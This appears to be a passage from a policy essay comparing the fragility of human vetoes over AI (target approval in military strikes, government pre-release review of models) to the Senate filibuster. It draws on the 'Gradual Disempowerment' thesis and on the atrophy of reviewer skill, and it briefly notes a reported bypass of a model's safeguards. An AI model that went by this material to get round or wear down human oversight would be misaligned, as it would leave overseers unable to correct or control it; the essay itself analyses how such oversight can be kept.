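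Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its findings. If Petraeus is right, someone had the power to stop the strike and did not use it.

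That would not prove that approval had become a formality, because a careful reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated record might have approved it too. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Better evidence would be how often reviewers rejected a target and how long they spent on each one.

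The military sets the pace of its own strikes, so it decides how much review they get. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record," a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause or an independent audit after a strike gravely harms civilians.

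### Washington's power to hold back a model

The US government's veto over new models began as a request for cooperation. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that a draft executive order would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. President Trump withdrew the draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies competing with China. The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

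The signed order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls the arrangement a "voluntary framework" and states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing of new models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, a bypass it considered minor.

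Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by July 1, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every developer, so the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a liberal advocacy group that criticizes the administration, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) also describes the framework as backed by the threat of export controls.

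The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" and notes that in October outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two assessments are not independent. Semafor reported that some companies might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them.

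The veto's legal basis is weak. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, export law does not easily support the veto, partly because the administration had rescinded a rule that would have created an export category for model weights. Just Security, a legal analysis site, predicted that courts would quickly block any licensing scheme without plausible statutory backing. But Anthropic and OpenAI complied without waiting for a court ruling.

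This veto is only nominally norm-based. A developer may lawfully decline to take part in the reviews, but it can't lawfully ignore export controls. The president can stop using those controls whenever he thinks a delay isn't worth it, as he decided about the 90-day review in May. Using the controls this way also somewhat resembles constitutional hardball. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government used export law for a purpose it was not designed for. It is harder to say that the government broke a settled understanding, since its promise not to require licenses was ten days old.

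### The argument for fragility

The Senate's experience suggests a general argument that human vetoes over AI will not last:

1. A norm-based veto lasts only while those able to remove it prefer to keep it.
2. As AI systems become more capable, each delay for human approval costs more.
3. Each company or country expects its competitors to remove their own vetoes.
4. Those in charge will therefore remove the veto, or keep it in form and never use it.

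The first premise is true almost by definition, but people can prefer to keep a veto for many reasons, including conviction and fear of blame. The conclusion follows only if the disadvantages described in the next two premises grow large enough to outweigh those reasons.

The faster an AI system works, the larger the share of its possible output it can lose by waiting for human approval. Suppose a system must get a person's approval for each decision before it starts the next, and approval always takes 10 minutes. If the system needs w minutes to reach a decision, it loses 10/(10 + w) of its possible output by waiting.

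| Time the system needs per decision | Decisions per day without approval | Decisions per day with approval | Share of output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 21 | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 72 | 50% |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 131 | 91% |
| 1 second | 86,400 | 144 | 99.8% |

The reviewer works at the same speed however fast the system is. By keeping the reviewer, the system's owner loses about three decisions a day if the system needs an hour per decision, and more than 86,000 if it needs a second. Making the system even faster would then add almost no decisions, because one reviewer can approve at most 144 a day.

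The owner could hire more reviewers or require approval only for the most important decisions. If one decision in 100 needs approval, a system that takes a minute per decision loses about 9 percent of its output instead of 91 percent. A system that takes a second per decision would still lose 86 percent, and to cut that loss to 9 percent, its owner would have to limit approval to one decision in 6,000. A veto confined to rare decisions, such as whether to release a new model, therefore reduces output much less than one that applies to routine work.

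Greater capability can also make the veto more valuable. A more powerful system may do more harm when it is wrong, so catching a mistake may be worth a longer wait. Whether people keep the veto for this reason depends on who would suffer from the mistake. A bank that stops reviewing its own trades loses its own money if the system fails, whereas the children in Minab had no say in how carefully anyone checked the targets.

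### "Gradual Disempowerment" and the pressure from competitors

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case for the premise about competitors. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Companies that keep strict human oversight would decide more slowly than rivals that hand decisions to AI, and might become uncompetitive. Countries that rely on people for defense or administration would face the same pressure from other countries.

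The paper's deeper argument is that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, people who want to keep a veto will have less power to insist on it.

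A human veto over AI could survive in form only. Politicians might still make the official decisions while relying on AI to advise them, draft the laws and carry them out. Oversight boards might remain but struggle to control the AI systems they oversee, because the decisions would be too complex for people to review without help from more AI.

Kulveit and colleagues favor limits, including laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to serve "mostly as stopgaps." Such limits reduce what AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, because the most powerful economies may otherwise be those where people have given up the most control. Kulveit and colleagues still think stopgaps could be important steps toward something more durable.

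Their argument is mostly theoretical. It explains why the pressure exists but doesn't measure it, so we can't use it to predict how quickly vetoes would disappear or whether other pressures might save them. The withdrawn draft order is a real case in which fear of a competitor shortened a review. But Trump signed an order with a 30-day review soon afterward, and the government then forced a leading American developer to withdraw its best models. So far, competition has weakened this veto without eliminating it.

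Competitive pressure also works differently than in the Senate. The two parties share one filibuster, so a majority that expects its opponents to abolish the filibuster can't save it by holding back. Each company or country has a separate veto over its own AI systems and can keep it after rivals have dropped theirs. It may fall behind, but expecting rivals to drop their vetoes isn't in itself a reason to drop its own first.

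### Whether anyone could punish or reverse the removal

Senate parties alternate in power, so a majority that abolishes a veto can expect its opponents to benefit later. Suppose a majority would gain 4 from abolishing a veto and lose 6 if its opponents later took control. If it were certain they would, it would keep the veto. If it thought the chance was only 50 percent, its expected loss would be 3, and it would abolish the veto. Fear of retaliation would deter it only if it thought the chance was above two-thirds.

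Human overseers don't take turns in power with the organizations that employ them, so a company that stops asking its staff to approve an AI system's decisions need not expect those staff to run the company later. Citizens can punish a government by voting it out, striking or refusing to serve, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these threats to weaken as governments need people less. If so, removing human vetoes would also reduce the penalty for removing more of them, and people might never regain the power to restore them.

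In 2026 at least some removals were still reversible. Anthropic could disable its two models for every customer because it controlled access to them. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that control, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A government that allows such a release therefore can't reverse it. Yet the government's framework exempted models with published weights as of August, though officials were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

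Rival countries might restrain each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did through nuclear arms control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, stress that those agreements relied on physical evidence. One treaty banned a Soviet missile that looked the same from the outside as a permitted one, so experts developed equipment to tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. A country would also find it hard to check whether another's officers really review their targets or just approve them. Senators, by contrast, can see at once when a majority abolishes a veto.

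Even verified agreements can lapse. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Skill that fades without use

A Senate minority can go years without filibustering and still know how to do it, because its members only need to know which bills they dislike. But a person who approves an AI system's decisions has to recognize which ones are wrong, and may lose that ability by relying on the system.

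Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how this could happen to whole institutions:

1. An institution comes to see human deliberation as a delay and an expense, so it bypasses people more often.
2. Its staff get less practice, and experts leave or move to other work.
3. The remaining staff can't challenge the system's decisions effectively.
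4. Their weaker judgment makes it seem reasonable to delegate even more.

People would keep their votes and formal authority, but little real power. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and rules direct more attention to high-impact problems. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, not observations of real institutions, so they are weak evidence about timing, though the mechanism is plausible without them.

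If this is right, one lesson from the Senate has to be reversed for AI oversight. The minority protects the filibuster by using it sparingly, but an overseer who almost never refuses an AI system's decisions may be losing the ability to tell when to refuse. A low refusal rate could also mean that the system is very good, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

An organization could test its reviewers' attention, as airports do when they insert false images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray displays. Sahoo goes further and proposes requiring people to deliberate on some high-impact decisions even when an AI system would decide better, so that they keep the ability to govern. This would sacrifice efficiency, which competitors would be reluctant to do under the fragility argument.

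### Putting the veto into law

Some human vetoes over AI could rest on law instead of voluntary restraint. A law could require a person's approval for certain decisions, or give the government a defined power to block dangerous models. A company could not then remove the veto by changing its policy, nor could a president by withdrawing an executive order.

Anthropic supported such a law even while objecting to the export controls. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with these issues. Part of the system needed for review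 already exists, because the June order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Just Security considers this a solid basis for mandatory review, but one that the administration has undermined by refusing to make it binding.

Because of the filibuster, such a law would probably need 60 votes in the Senate to pass and another 60 to repeal. The votes to pass it would be hard to get while many politicians worry about China. If the Senate ended the legislative filibuster, the law would lose its protection from repeal by a simple majority there, but repeal would still require the agreement of both chambers and usually the president.

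A law can also preserve a veto that nobody uses. Congress could require an officer to approve every target, but requiring the officer to pay attention would be much harder. A power to block models has no effect if the president prefers not to block any. Kulveit and colleagues would add that giving the state more power to protect people from AI companies also makes people more dependent on the state, which may have its own reasons to stop serving them.

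### Who gains from keeping the veto

The legislative filibuster is the hardest case for the fragility argument, because majorities have kept it even though it blocks much of what they want to pass. Such a veto may survive partly because individual senators benefit from it, though the blue slip for trial judges is clearer evidence of this than the filibuster.

Senators are unusual, however, because they can vote to keep the vetoes they benefit from. An analyst who reviews targets may value the job and the responsibility, but has no vote on whether the military keeps the review. But a profession with a legal right to veto AI decisions in its field, and enough political influence to keep that right, might defend it just to protect its members' jobs, even after the veto had stopped doing any good.

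Among the AI vetoes in use in 2026, the government's power over new models probably has the best-placed defender, the president. It gives him influence over some of the country's most valuable companies, so he has a reason besides safety to keep it. That influence also makes the power easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that holds back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened.
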